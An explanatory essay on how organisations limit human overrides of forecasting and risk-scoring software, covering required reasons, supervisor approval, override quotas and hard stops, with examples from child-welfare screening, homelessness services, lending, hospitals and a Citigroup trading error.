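Floors and caps restrict adjustments by size, which is often a poor guide to whether the planner has information that the software lacks. A company can instead allow adjustments of any size but make each one more work by requiring the planner to give a reason or get a colleague's approval.

### What a small cost filters out

Suppose each case of forecast error costs the ketchup manufacturer £1, and explaining an override takes £5 worth of the planner's time. A planner who knows that a supermarket has just added 20 cases to its order will save £20 by raising the forecast, so the explanation is worth writing.

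Now suppose the planner has only a hunch, with a 55% chance that demand will be 20 cases above the forecast and a 45% chance that it will be 20 below. If the planner leaves the forecast alone, it will be off by 20 cases either way. If the planner raises it by 20, it will be off by either 0 or 40, which averages 18. Acting on the hunch therefore saves £2 on average but costs £5, so a planner who compares the two amounts will leave the forecast alone.

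Both adjustments are the same size, and having to write an explanation stops only the one the planner is unsure about. The same hunch about 200 cases would save £20, enough to justify the explanation. But the planner has no reason to enlarge an adjustment, as they would under a minimum size, because explaining an adjustment of 20 cases takes as long as explaining one of 200.

The earlier model, in which overrides hurt in routine cases and help in event cases, shows how much requiring a reason or a second person's approval could achieve. The table assumes that the requirement deters some overrides of each kind, regardless of size.

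| Routine overrides still made | Event overrides still made | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 100 |
| None | All | 32.5 |
| Half | All | 66 |
| A quarter | Three quarters | 87 |
| Half | Half | 141 |
| None | None | 182.5 |

A perfect filter would reduce the error to 32.5, compared with 50 under a 29-unit floor if planners simply drop their smaller changes. The filter does better mainly because planners can still make small corrections in event cases. A filter that deters routine and event overrides equally is worse than none. A filter improves on free overrides only if the share of event overrides that planners give up is less than 45% of the share of routine ones. For example, if they give up 60% of routine overrides, they must give up less than 27% of event overrides.

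The filter therefore depends on people being surer when they are right, which is more likely when they know the business. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong et al., 2015) cites a count by Sanders and Ritzman in which adjustments helped in six of eight studies of people with relevant knowledge, but in one of seven studies of people without it.

Feedback may not be enough to correct misplaced confidence. *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts* (Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence, 2008) describes an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which graduate students earned money for accurate forecasts. The screen showed their earnings so far and what they would have earned by accepting the software's forecasts. The students kept adjusting the forecasts, although it was costing them money. A small additional cost might not have stopped them either.

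### Asking for a reason

Requiring a reason has an advantage over imposing a delay or an extra click, because it is less trouble for people who have a reason than for people who don't. Goodwin (2000) compared requiring a reason with two other ways of discouraging needless changes to statistical forecasts, in a task where foreseeable special events sometimes disrupted the usual pattern.

In one version, the statistical forecast was the default and people had to explicitly request a change. In another, they had to record a reason for the change. In a third, they had to enter the size of the adjustment (such as "add 200") instead of a new forecast (such as "1,200"). The explicit request and the required reason both made forecasts more accurate, while asking for the size worked less well.

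Armstrong and colleagues describe an experiment with 48 participants. Those without specific instructions adjusted 85% of the forecasts, and their final forecasts had a median error of 10%. Those who had to pick a reason from a list adjusted 35%, and their final forecasts had a median error of 3.6%.

According to Goodwin and colleagues, requiring a reason significantly reduced unnecessary adjustments without making people less likely to make beneficial ones. Even having to answer "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" reduced unnecessary adjustments. An experiment of this size could easily fail to detect a modest loss of beneficial adjustments, but the fall in adjustments from 85% to 35% is too large to be mostly a loss of beneficial ones.

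The people who gave reasons were still less accurate than the statistical forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues write that the adjusted forecasts in both groups were "2.8% less accurate" than the originals, but this can't be true of both groups because their errors differed so much. The 2.8% is probably the median error of the unadjusted forecasts. If so, adjusting added about 7 percentage points to the median error when no reason was required and less than 1 point when one was. A median also barely reflects errors on special events if they are rare.

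The size floor in Sydney did much worse. It reduced the share of forecasts that students adjusted only from 38% to 29%, and it discouraged useful changes. The two experiments used different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show how much better it is to require a reason. The Sydney students could also keep the statistical forecast by moving on, which may be why even the control group made adjustments far less often than Goodwin's uninstructed participants.

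Still, the difference has a good explanation. The Sydney floor was meant to test whether the student had a serious reason for the adjustment, but it checked only the number, while Goodwin's rule required the reason.

Planners can also easily pick a reason from a list dishonestly. A planner who uses the form every day may learn to click the first item without reading the rest, and one under pressure from the sales department can enter "sales department expects growth". It is usually easy to find a respectable reason for a politically motivated adjustment like this. In a survey of 45 managers that Armstrong and colleagues cite, 64% believed that forecasts were often politically motivated.

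But the company can at least check the reasons against the results. If adjustments for promotions improve the forecast and adjustments for expected growth make it worse, it can keep allowing the first kind and ask for more evidence for the second. A floor doesn't provide this information. Armstrong and colleagues report that few companies document the reasons for adjustments, so most can't make this comparison.

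### Approval at a child-welfare hotline

Getting a second person's approval takes more effort than choosing a reason from a list, and might discourage people from correcting serious errors. A mistake in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers check whether it did.

Staff at the county's hotline for possible child abuse and neglect decide whether to *screen in* each call, which means sending it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that predicts, from administrative records, the risk that the child will be placed outside the home or that someone will call about the child again. The tool shows a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of placement is 18 or more, it labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but staff can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

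The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, which made some of the scores shown to staff wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made up to December 2017. Most of the errors were small. The table shows how often staff screened in calls when the tool was right and when it was wrong.

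| Calls | Screened in |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Other calls with a score of 11 to 15 shown | about 30% |

Staff were least likely to miss a needed override when the score was too low. They screened in calls that should have had the mandatory label at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among screened-in calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose score had been too low, but only 15% of the others.

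Staff were less successful at avoiding needless investigations. Their correction for scores that were too high was clear only among the highest scores. They screened out 43% of the calls that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all calls with that label. The need for approval therefore didn't stop them from rejecting the tool's advice, but they still sent most of the wrongly labelled calls for investigation.

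Staff overrode wrong scores even when they needed approval, as De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasise, but the effect was larger for calls with scores that were too low, where staff could order an investigation without approval. The study has no group of staff who could screen out mandatory calls without approval, so it can't show how many good overrides the approval rule prevented or whether supervisors stopped bad ones.

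Staff may not have noticed that the scores were wrong, either. They heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves, so they could respond to a dangerous situation without knowing that the tool had underestimated it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, who failed to catch the worst predictions, had only the facts that the model had used.

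One possible weakness is that some scores differed because the records had changed since the call, not because of the fault. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the original score would look too low because staff had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes had less effect than the fault.

The county requires a second opinion before staff ignore a high score, because doing so might leave a child in danger, but not before they investigate a family with a low score. A manufacturer could similarly require approval only for increases in the forecast, which have a worse record than reductions. Planners could then make most of their useful reductions without delay.

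### What a second reviewer adds

Requiring approval makes overriding harder, and the second person is also supposed to catch mistakes. Suppose a planner proposes 60 good overrides and 40 bad ones. A reviewer who approves 90% of the good ones and half of the bad ones leaves 54 good and 20 bad. A reviewer who knows only what the planner has written, and approves 90% of everything, leaves 54 good and 36 bad. In the second case, the company has paid for reviews that left the proportion of bad overrides unchanged at 40%.

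A reviewer may also make changes of their own. Önkal and colleagues gave 86 business students in Turkey the same forecasts of 18 invented share prices. Half believed the forecasts came straight from software, and half believed an expert had already adjusted them. Students changed 73% of the supposedly original forecasts and 72% of the supposedly adjusted ones. Their changes to the adjusted ones were slightly larger, averaging 7.6% compared with 6.7%.

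In interviews afterwards, most students who had received "original" forecasts said they would have made fewer changes if someone had already worked on the forecasts. The experiment suggests they were wrong, at least about single-figure forecasts. For forecasts given as a range, labelling them as already worked on reduced the share that students changed from 84% to 79%.

A second experiment, with 128 students, used forecasts that an expert had actually adjusted. Some students also saw the expert's explanation, the original forecast or both.

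| What students saw with the adjusted forecast | Forecasts changed again |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 77% |
| Original forecast | 77% |
| Explanation | 52% |
| Explanation and original forecast | 57% |

The explanations persuaded students to leave more of the forecasts unchanged, but this didn't make the final forecasts significantly more accurate. The expert's adjustments had not improved on the software's forecasts. A company that requires planners to explain their overrides to a reviewer should therefore expect more approvals, whether or not the explanations are good.

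Önkal and colleagues also warn that two people may adjust a forecast for the same reason. If the planner adds 200 cases for a promotion and the sales manager adds another 150 for the same promotion, the factory makes 150 cases too many. Showing the manager the original forecast and the planner's reason would make the duplication easier to spot. A reviewer who could only accept or reject the planner's figure could not add the promotion a second time.

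These students had no information about the companies whose shares they forecast and no responsibility for the result. A reviewer with a different job and real authority may do much better. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank that required a risk manager's approval for loans above a certain level of estimated risk. Applications just above and just below that level should be similar except for the approval requirement, so comparing them isolates its effect. Risk managers' involvement reduced the default rate by more than half.

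That is a large benefit, but a default rate counts only bad loans that the bank granted. Risk managers could also have lowered it by rejecting many applicants who would have repaid, and those mistakes would not appear in the figure.

### Proposals written for the reviewer

People may change what they propose when they know someone will review it. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found that small-business loan officers subject to internal control proposed inflated credit ratings for their clients. The credit officers who had to approve the ratings expected this and partly reversed the inflation.

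Suppose a bank rates clients from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest, and the reviewer usually takes off one point. A loan officer who thinks a client deserves a 6 proposes a 7, and the reviewer reduces it to 6. The final rating is right, but the bank's records make it look as if the officer made a mistake and the reviewer corrected it. A new officer who honestly proposes a 6 ends up with a 5, and will soon learn to propose a 7 as well.

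The number of corrections is therefore a poor measure of how useful the reviewer is, because some corrections only undo exaggerations that the review itself encouraged. To measure the benefit, the bank would have to compare final ratings with and without a review, as Berg did with default rates.

### Changing the inputs

Bank staff who aren't allowed to change a rating at all may still be able to change the information the software uses to calculate it. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, a 2013 working paper by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, studied loans that depended only on *hard information*, meaning facts that can be entered as numbers or categories. The bank in the study rewarded loan officers for the volume of loans they made.

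The officers increasingly entered the same application several times, which moved it over the cut-off for approval. Berg and colleagues confirmed this by comparing applications on either side of the cut-off and by looking at what happened when the bank changed it. The later journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), uses almost 250,000 loan applications and concludes that officers significantly manipulated the ratings.

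The more times an officer entered an application, the more likely the customer was to default. An officer might have had an honest reason to enter an application again, such as correcting a mistyped income or adding a missing payslip. But if officers had only been correcting honest mistakes, there would be no obvious reason for those loans to be worse.

Such changes to the inputs don't appear in override statistics, which compare the software's output with the final decision. Suppose an applicant scores 48 when the cut-off is 50, and the officer enters lower living costs until the score reaches 51. The software now recommends the loan, and the officer approves it. The bank's records show no override, and if the customer defaults, the mistake looks like the software's.

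A planner could do the same with a sales forecast. If raising it from 1,000 to 1,200 needs the sales manager's approval, the planner might add a doubtful promotion to the calendar so that the software itself forecasts 1,200. The company would see fewer overrides after introducing the approval rule and might conclude that its planners had become more disciplined. If the software is later trained on the false promotion, it may also underestimate the effect of real ones.

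Changing inputs raised profit in the later experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, so it isn't harmful in itself. But that company had invited its merchants to make the changes and could measure the result. People who change inputs to get around a rule have a reason to disguise the changes as ordinary data entry, which makes them harder to evaluate.

A bank can detect many of these changes by saving every version of an application and comparing the first score with the last. It should look especially at applications that end up just over the cut-off after several attempts. The simplest way to correct the statistics is to count any change a person makes to an input after seeing the output as an override, and to ask for the same reason or approval.

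## Limiting the number of overrides

Explaining every override takes a planner time. Under an override quota, such as 20 changes to 200 forecasts each month, each override instead leaves the planner with one fewer to use later. The planner must therefore judge whether changing a forecast is worth using one of the 20.

### What a saved override is worth

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a limit on overrides using the example of a caseworker who places homeless households. In each period, two households arrive for one available place. The default gives it to the more vulnerable household. The caseworker can override the default when the other household would benefit more, but at most *K* times in *T* periods. The gain from an override, Δ, is how much more the other household would benefit, or zero if it would not benefit more.

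The caseworker sees the current gain but not the later ones, and knows only how often useful overrides arise and how large their gains tend to be. Let *W*(*t*, *k*) be the total gain the caseworker can expect from having *k* overrides with *t* periods left. Using an override now leaves *k* − 1 for the remaining *t* − 1 periods, so the value of saving it is

*d* = *W*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *W*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1)

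The best rule is to override when Δ is at least *d* and otherwise to wait. This gives the recursion

*W*(*t*, *k*) = *W*(*t* − 1, *k*) + average of (Δ − *d*) when Δ is above *d*, and zero otherwise

*W* is zero when no periods or no overrides are left, so anyone who knows the distribution of gains can calculate *W* by working backwards from the last period.

A quota therefore discourages overrides much as the fixed adjustment costs discussed earlier do, but its effect is stronger when many periods remain and weaker when many overrides remain. A caseworker with at least as many overrides as periods left has no reason to save any.

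### One override for two months

Suppose the ketchup planner may make only one override in two months. Each month, there is a 50% chance that an override would be useful. The gain from a useful override follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 cases, so most gains are below 10 and a few are much larger.

An override saved for the second month is worth 5 cases on average, because there is a 50% chance of gaining an average of 10. The planner should therefore use it in the first month only for a gain of at least 5. An exponential gain with a mean of 10 exceeds 5 with probability *e*^(−0.5), or about 0.61, so the planner uses the override in the first month with probability 0.5 × 0.61, or about 0.30. The probability of using it in the second month is 0.70 × 0.5, or about 0.35, because the planner still has it with probability of about 0.70 and has a use for it half the time. The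 expected number of overrides is about 0.65, compared with 1 if there were no quota.

Gains average 15 cases in the first month, counting only those that pass the threshold, and 10 in the second. The expected total gain is 0.30 × 15 + 0.35 × 10, or about 8.0 cases, compared with 10 without a quota. Dividing 8.0 by 0.65 gives an average gain of about 12.3 cases per override.

The quota reduced the number of overrides by 35% and raised their average value by 23%, so their total benefit fell by 20%. This loss occurred even though nobody exaggerated an adjustment or behaved unwisely. About three quarters of it came from useful overrides that the planner couldn't make in the second month because the override had already been used. The rest came from small gains that the planner passed up in the first month.

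The planner in this example never makes a harmful override, so the quota was bound to reduce the benefit. Pokharel and colleagues' model shows how a skilled person should use a limited number of overrides, but it can't tell us whether the limit is a good idea.

The planner should be much choosier over longer periods. If the gains follow the same distribution and the planner has one override for a year, the threshold in the first month is about 19.5 cases, almost twice the average useful gain. With two overrides for three months, that threshold is only about 2 cases.

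### Why rare large gains make people wait

If every gain in the example were 100 times as large, the planner would use the override in the first month as often as before. The override saved for the second month would be worth 500 cases instead of 5, so the threshold for using it in the first month would also be 100 times as high.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides. Their proof covers *location-scale families*, which are sets of distributions made by shifting or stretching the same basic shape. Stretching the benefits multiplies the current gain and the value of waiting by the same number, so it doesn't change which is larger. Adding an equal amount to every household's benefit doesn't change this either, because the gain is the difference between two households' benefits.

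A planner who overestimates the gain from every override by 50%, including future overrides, will therefore still make the best use of a quota. The same planner would override too often if each override required a written explanation, because the gains would look larger while the time needed to write an explanation stayed the same.

The shape of the distribution matters. Throughout the table, a useful override has a 50% chance of being available and an average gain of 10 cases, and the planner has one override for two months.

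| Gain from a useful override | Used in the first month | Expected overrides | Average gain per override | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 50% | 0.75 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Exponential | 30% | 0.65 | 12.3 | 8.0 |
| 2 in nine cases out of ten, 82 in the tenth | 5% | 0.53 | 16.9 | 8.9 |

The threshold is 5 cases in every row. If all useful gains are 10, waiting can't bring a better opportunity, so the planner takes the first one. If most gains are 2 and a few are 82, the planner skips the small ones. In that case the quota makes overrides rarest and largest but does the least harm, because the planner mainly gives up overrides that were worth little. How much rarer and larger a quota makes overrides is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does.

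Pokharel and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations with two periods and one override. The caseworker used the override in the first period about 33% of the time when large gains were very unlikely, and about 4% of the time when gains followed a distribution with rare but extremely large values. They warn that their estimates for such extreme distributions can be unstable.

### When the planner misjudges the gains

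The caseworker in the model knows exactly how much each override would achieve, but a real planner has to estimate this, and a quota encourages the planner to make the overrides with the highest estimates.

Suppose the planner could improve any of ten forecasts by 10 cases, but the planner's estimates of these gains have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. If the quota allows one override, the planner will choose the forecast with the highest estimated gain. That estimate will average about 17.7 cases, although the real gain is still 10. The planner has picked the forecast whose gain was most overestimated, and picking one at random would have produced the same improvement.

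If real gains differ too, the highest estimates will reflect both real differences and errors. In the earlier model of routine and event cases, the result depends heavily on the balance between the two. Suppose the planner sees 1,000 forecasts together, may change 57 of them, and picks the ones that seem to need the largest adjustments. A floor of 29 units would let through the same overrides if nobody inflated a smaller adjustment to reach it, so the quota has the same effect as that floor. It halves the mean squared error when the software makes the rare large errors, but does harm when the planner makes them, because the planner then uses the quota on mistaken overrides.

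Under a quota, as under a rule that requires a reason for each override, planners gain nothing by enlarging an adjustment to get it accepted. But if surplus stock won't spoil, a planner who expects the software to be 20 cases too low in each of the next three months might add 60 cases at once, using one override instead of three.

Pokharel and colleagues suggest that a threshold could still be the best rule when people estimate gains imperfectly, if they apply it to the gain they should expect given the evidence. In the example of the ten forecasts, they would have to recognise that the estimate of 17.7 is probably too high. People who overestimate their own judgment are unlikely to make this correction. The bail judges whose overrides were mostly no better than random would have needed to know which of their overrides were good.

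Another difficulty arises in the last month of the period, when a leftover override has no future value and the best threshold is therefore zero. This does no harm in the model, where the planner can always tell whether an override would help. In practice, a planner with five overrides left on the last day of the month may use them on hunches. Letting planners carry unused overrides into the next month would reduce this temptation.

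The model also assumes that the gain in one period is independent of the gain in the next. A software fault breaks this assumption. If a bad data feed makes all 200 forecasts 30 cases too high, a planner allowed to change only 20 of them can remove 600 cases of surplus, and the other 180 forecasts will still produce 5,400. The planner may also have used the month's quota on promotions before the fault appears. A quota meant to stop scattered bad overrides should therefore make an exception for faults that affect many forecasts together, for example by letting the planner apply a single correction to all of them.

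### Placing homeless households in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and uses more resources. The services had no quota on overrides. They also had no formal rule that set a default, so the researchers had to reconstruct one.

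They trained a small decision tree to predict placements from 34 facts about each household, such as income, health and number of children. They treated the tree's prediction as what a typical caseworker would have done, and counted any other placement as an override. By this measure, caseworkers overrode about 21% of the defaults.

The researchers separated upgrades, in which a caseworker gave transitional housing to a household with a predicted place in a shelter, from downgrades in the other direction. The table shows how the odds of each changed. (The odds of an override are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

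| Condition | Odds of an upgrade | Odds of a downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 more households left transitional housing in the previous week | 10% higher* | 19% lower |
| 5.7 more households left emergency shelter in the previous week | 16% lower | 16% higher |
| Monday, compared with Tuesday to Friday | 14% higher* | 24% higher |
| Weekend, compared with Tuesday to Friday | 19% lower* | 36% lower |

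\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Overrides therefore tended to depend on where places were free. When households left transitional housing, caseworkers moved fewer people out of it and perhaps moved more people in. In the model, spare capacity lowers the threshold for using an override, as a larger quota would.

A simpler explanation is that caseworkers can't place a household in a full building. Pokharel and colleagues argue that availability alone does not explain the pattern, because they compared households with the same predicted placement. But the tree's predictions did not account for how many places were free. If it predicted transitional housing for a family when every unit was occupied, placing the family in a shelter would count as an override even if the caseworker had no choice. The researchers accept that the result can't distinguish their model from the general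 idea that scarcity affects discretion, and they describe the result as a consistency check.

The calendar pattern is even harder to interpret. The odds of an override in either direction were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Overrides were also more common in October, when the US federal fiscal year begins, than in November, December or June. Pokharel and colleagues connect this pattern to their prediction that people use overrides early when gains are fairly similar.

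Their simulations offer limited support for that connection. With 20 periods, five overrides and few very large gains, the predicted rate of overriding was almost constant. In the two-period simulations, only one of the distributions they tested made people more likely to act on a useful override in the first period than in the second, and only slightly.

The direction of the overrides is also a problem for the budget explanation. An upgrade uses up scarce housing, and the researchers treat it as spending the budget, while a downgrade saves housing for somebody else. If caseworkers had been spending a fresh budget, the pattern should have been clearest for upgrades. But the rise on Mondays was statistically significant only for downgrades, and upgrades showed no clear peak in October.

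Pokharel and colleagues describe several other possible causes. Fewer staff work at weekends, so difficult decisions may wait until Monday, and households that have waited may be in worse condition than usual. They also tested whether caseworkers responded more strongly to spare transitional housing as the fiscal year went on, and found no evidence of this. They conclude that the data can't distinguish a rationed budget from these explanations.

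Some of the measured overrides may also be errors by the decision tree. There is no independent record of the normal routine, so nobody can estimate how many. The researchers got similar results with smaller and larger trees, so the results are less likely to depend on the choice of tree. But with every tree, they had to infer the routine from the placements themselves.

*Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel et al., 2023), an earlier study of discretion in homelessness services, is more useful for judging whether a quota could work. It found that caseworkers mostly used discretion for less vulnerable households. The households they moved to more intensive help benefited significantly more than randomly chosen ones would have, while those they moved to less intensive help showed no matching loss. A quota requires people to recognise the cases in which an override is worth most, and these caseworkers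 could apparently recognise some of them.

### Ceilings on overrides of risk scores

Criminal justice agencies have come closer to setting quotas. Prison and probation staff often score a person's risk with a tool, and can then override the resulting risk or security level. Some guidelines state how often staff should override it.

In a 2003 brief for the US National Institute of Corrections, James Austin wrote that staff should use discretionary overrides for 5 to 15% of the prisoners they classify. This range excludes overrides that an agency's policy requires, such as those that keep certain prisoners out of low-security facilities.

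The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a widely used tool for assessing the risk of reoffending, has a similar guideline. Its publisher, MHS, explains in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* that, according to the tool's manual, assessors should override fewer than 10% of cases and record the reason when they do.

These figures are guidelines, and neither description suggests that the software refuses an override once staff reach the limit. Actual override rates vary widely. MHS cites a study of 15,744 people in Quebec in which assessors overrode 4.1% of scores. In another study, assessors overrode 35% of scores for sex offenders and 15% for other offenders, both well above the recommended limit.

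Several studies have found that overrides make risk levels less accurate. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty) used data on young people from across Ohio and found that the original risk levels predicted reoffending better than the adjusted ones, though both were predictive. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied US federal supervision officers and found that overrides changed risk levels without improving prediction. In the study with the 35% rate for sex offenders, overrides made the tool worse at predicting general, violent and sexual reoffending.

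This evidence compares scores with and without overrides, so it doesn't show what effect a limit on overrides would have. A brief search turned up no study that measured accuracy before and after an agency introduced or changed such a limit. The effect would depend on which overrides staff gave up.

Suppose officers override 200 of 1,000 risk levels, correcting 80 errors and creating 120. The overrides add a net 40 errors. A 10% ceiling would reduce the overrides to 100.

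| Overrides that remain under the ceiling | Errors corrected | Errors created | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 40 | 60 | 20 more errors |
| Mostly the good ones | 70 | 30 | 40 fewer errors |
| Mostly the bad ones | 30 | 70 | 40 more errors |

In the last row, halving the number of overrides has achieved nothing.

There is some reason to worry about that last row. In the Quebec study, about three quarters of the overrides raised a person's risk level. Assessors were especially likely to raise it for low-risk people who had committed a violent or sexual crime and behaved in an intimidating or controlling way. The researchers, Frechette and Lussier, suggest that assessors give too much weight to rare catastrophes compared with more common events. An officer who thinks this way and has few overrides will probably save them for the most alarming cases, which is the best strategy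 in the model when rare gains are very large. But overrides have had a poor record, at least for sex offenders.

Measures of predictive accuracy may be unfair to such officers. If an override leads to closer supervision and prevents a murder, the officer's prediction will look wrong because the person did not reoffend. Tools that predict any reoffending also count a shoplifting charge and a serious assault as the same outcome. But an officer who closely supervises a harmless person for years may never discover the mistake.

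Who holds the quota also affects how people use it. An officer with ten overrides a month can save one for later, but if a whole office shares 100, an officer who waits may find that colleagues have used them all, so everyone has a reason to override early. Checking only the office's average rate at the end of the year limits overrides even less, because one officer can override 40% of cases while the others override almost none.

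An agency that wants to limit the number of overrides could introduce the limit in some offices before others and compare the results. As with a size cap, officers should also record the overrides they would have made without the limit, which would help show whether they gave up their worst overrides or their best.

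## Hard stops and systems without an override

A planner who has used up this month's quota can change forecasts again next month. Under a hard stop, the planner has to get someone else to lift the block, and some systems allow no override at all. Either restriction prevents many scattered human mistakes, but it also keeps the planner from making an exception when the software's rule is wrong.

### When removing overrides reduces errors

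Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide 1,000 claims a month, and the software normally gets 2% of them wrong. Staff can override the software, and they correct 60% of its wrong decisions but also overturn 3% of its right ones. Then a bad update causes the software to get 30% of claims wrong for a month.

| Final errors | With overrides | Without overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 8 missed + 29 unnecessary = 37 | 20 |
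| Month with the fault | 120 missed + 21 unnecessary = 141 | 300 |

Removing overrides cuts errors by almost half in a normal month but more than doubles them in a faulty month. Over a year with one faulty month, the office makes slightly fewer errors without overrides (520, compared with about 552 with them), but with two faulty months it makes more (800, compared with about 656).

Let *r* be the share of cases the software gets wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that staff correct and *u* the share of right decisions that they overturn. Removing overrides reduces the number of errors when

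(1 − *r*)*u* > *rc*

With the numbers above, this is true as long as the software is wrong in fewer than about 4.8% of cases. An office that measures *r* in a year when it is low may therefore have sound reasons to remove overrides, but end up with more errors if *r* later rises above that level.

How long a fault lasts also depends on whether staff can override decisions. In this example, they would override about 41 decisions in a normal month and 201 in the faulty one, and a manager would probably notice the jump. Without overrides, the office has to wait for complaints or an audit to reveal the fault. Staff who never intervene may also lose the skill to recognise one.

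The example assumes that staff catch errors as well during the fault as before it, which is plausible only if they have their own information, as the Allegheny County hotline staff did.

### A near-hard stop for a dangerous drug combination

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs together, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a stricter method.

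The researchers assigned nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to one of two groups. One group continued to receive phone calls. For the other, an alert blocked any order that would combine the two drugs. Clinicians could get past the alert by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. The trial began in August 2006, and the researchers planned to run it for seven months.

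The alert appeared 194 times, and clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes in 43% of cases. That is about half the rate in the control group, where clinicians reordered in 86.5% of the 148 cases that would have triggered the alert. Strom and Schinnar write that the alert made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the adjusted odds. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

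The hospital's review board, which must approve research on patients, first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold such a promising alert from the control group. But it ended the trial early because four patients in the alert group had delayed or missed treatment. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. Two others received warfarin late, by one day and three days. Their medical records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk too serious to continue.

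The alerts in that group involved 52 patients, so about one in 13 experienced a delay or omission. With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 2% to 19%. The researchers looked for delays that the alert caused, so there is no matching figure for the control group.

The alert's benefit is harder to measure. The trial recorded whether clinicians repeated an order, not whether patients bled. If a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed, that would count as a success. Strom and Schinnar accept that the trial doesn't show whether the alert did more good than harm.

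The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. The alert told clinicians to call the pharmacy if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, but told those ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first. It gave no instructions for a patient who needed both, and two of the four problems involved warfarin.

### Other evidence from hospitals

A weaker alert, which clinicians had to respond to but could then override, achieved much less. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested it as a warning against prescribing warfarin with certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. It did not work detectably better than a standard alert that required no response.

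A systematic review of hard stops in health records, summarised by the technology publisher TechTarget, included four studies that compared hard stops with soft ones. Hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for physically restraining patients, staff renewed the orders equally quickly with either type. Eleven studies reported unintended effects, including delays in care, more frequent alerts and staff avoiding the blocked procedure. No study compared how often patients came to harm under the two types of alert.

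One of the successful hard stops prevented unnecessary duplicate laboratory tests and saved significantly more money than a soft stop. A hard stop is easy to justify here because waiting for a repeat test usually does the patient little harm.

Clinicians dismiss most soft stops, so hospitals may want to turn them into hard stops. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, but also evidence that many alerts are not clinically relevant.

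Suppose a hospital's software shows 100 alerts, ten of them for dangerous orders. Clinicians override 90 alerts, including five of the dangerous ones. If the hospital makes these alerts hard stops, it will prevent those five dangerous orders and block 85 harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if a dangerous order does more than 17 times as much harm as a needless block.

Reducing false alarms first would improve either type of alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. To identify false alarms, it looks for evidence that a patient can tolerate a drug despite an allergy warning.

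A complete block makes the most sense when an order has no legitimate exception. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, Strom gives the example of ordering isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

Dismissible warnings can fail to stop even enormous mistakes. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit of the share index was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

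The trader checked the total, but a data feed was unavailable and the software had used −1 as the price. The total therefore showed as −58,000,000, which looked right.

A window then appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which also fined the firm, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft, and the trader could dismiss them all with one click. The trader did so without scrolling through the list, then clicked "OK" on a confirmation that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion.

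| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop 58 orders | −$248 billion |
| Trader dismisses the soft warnings and confirms the rest | $196 billion |
| Trading system rejects seven orders | −$7 billion |
| Trading system begins selling | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend 242 orders during trading | −$163 billion |
| Sales completed before the trader cancels | $1.4 billion |

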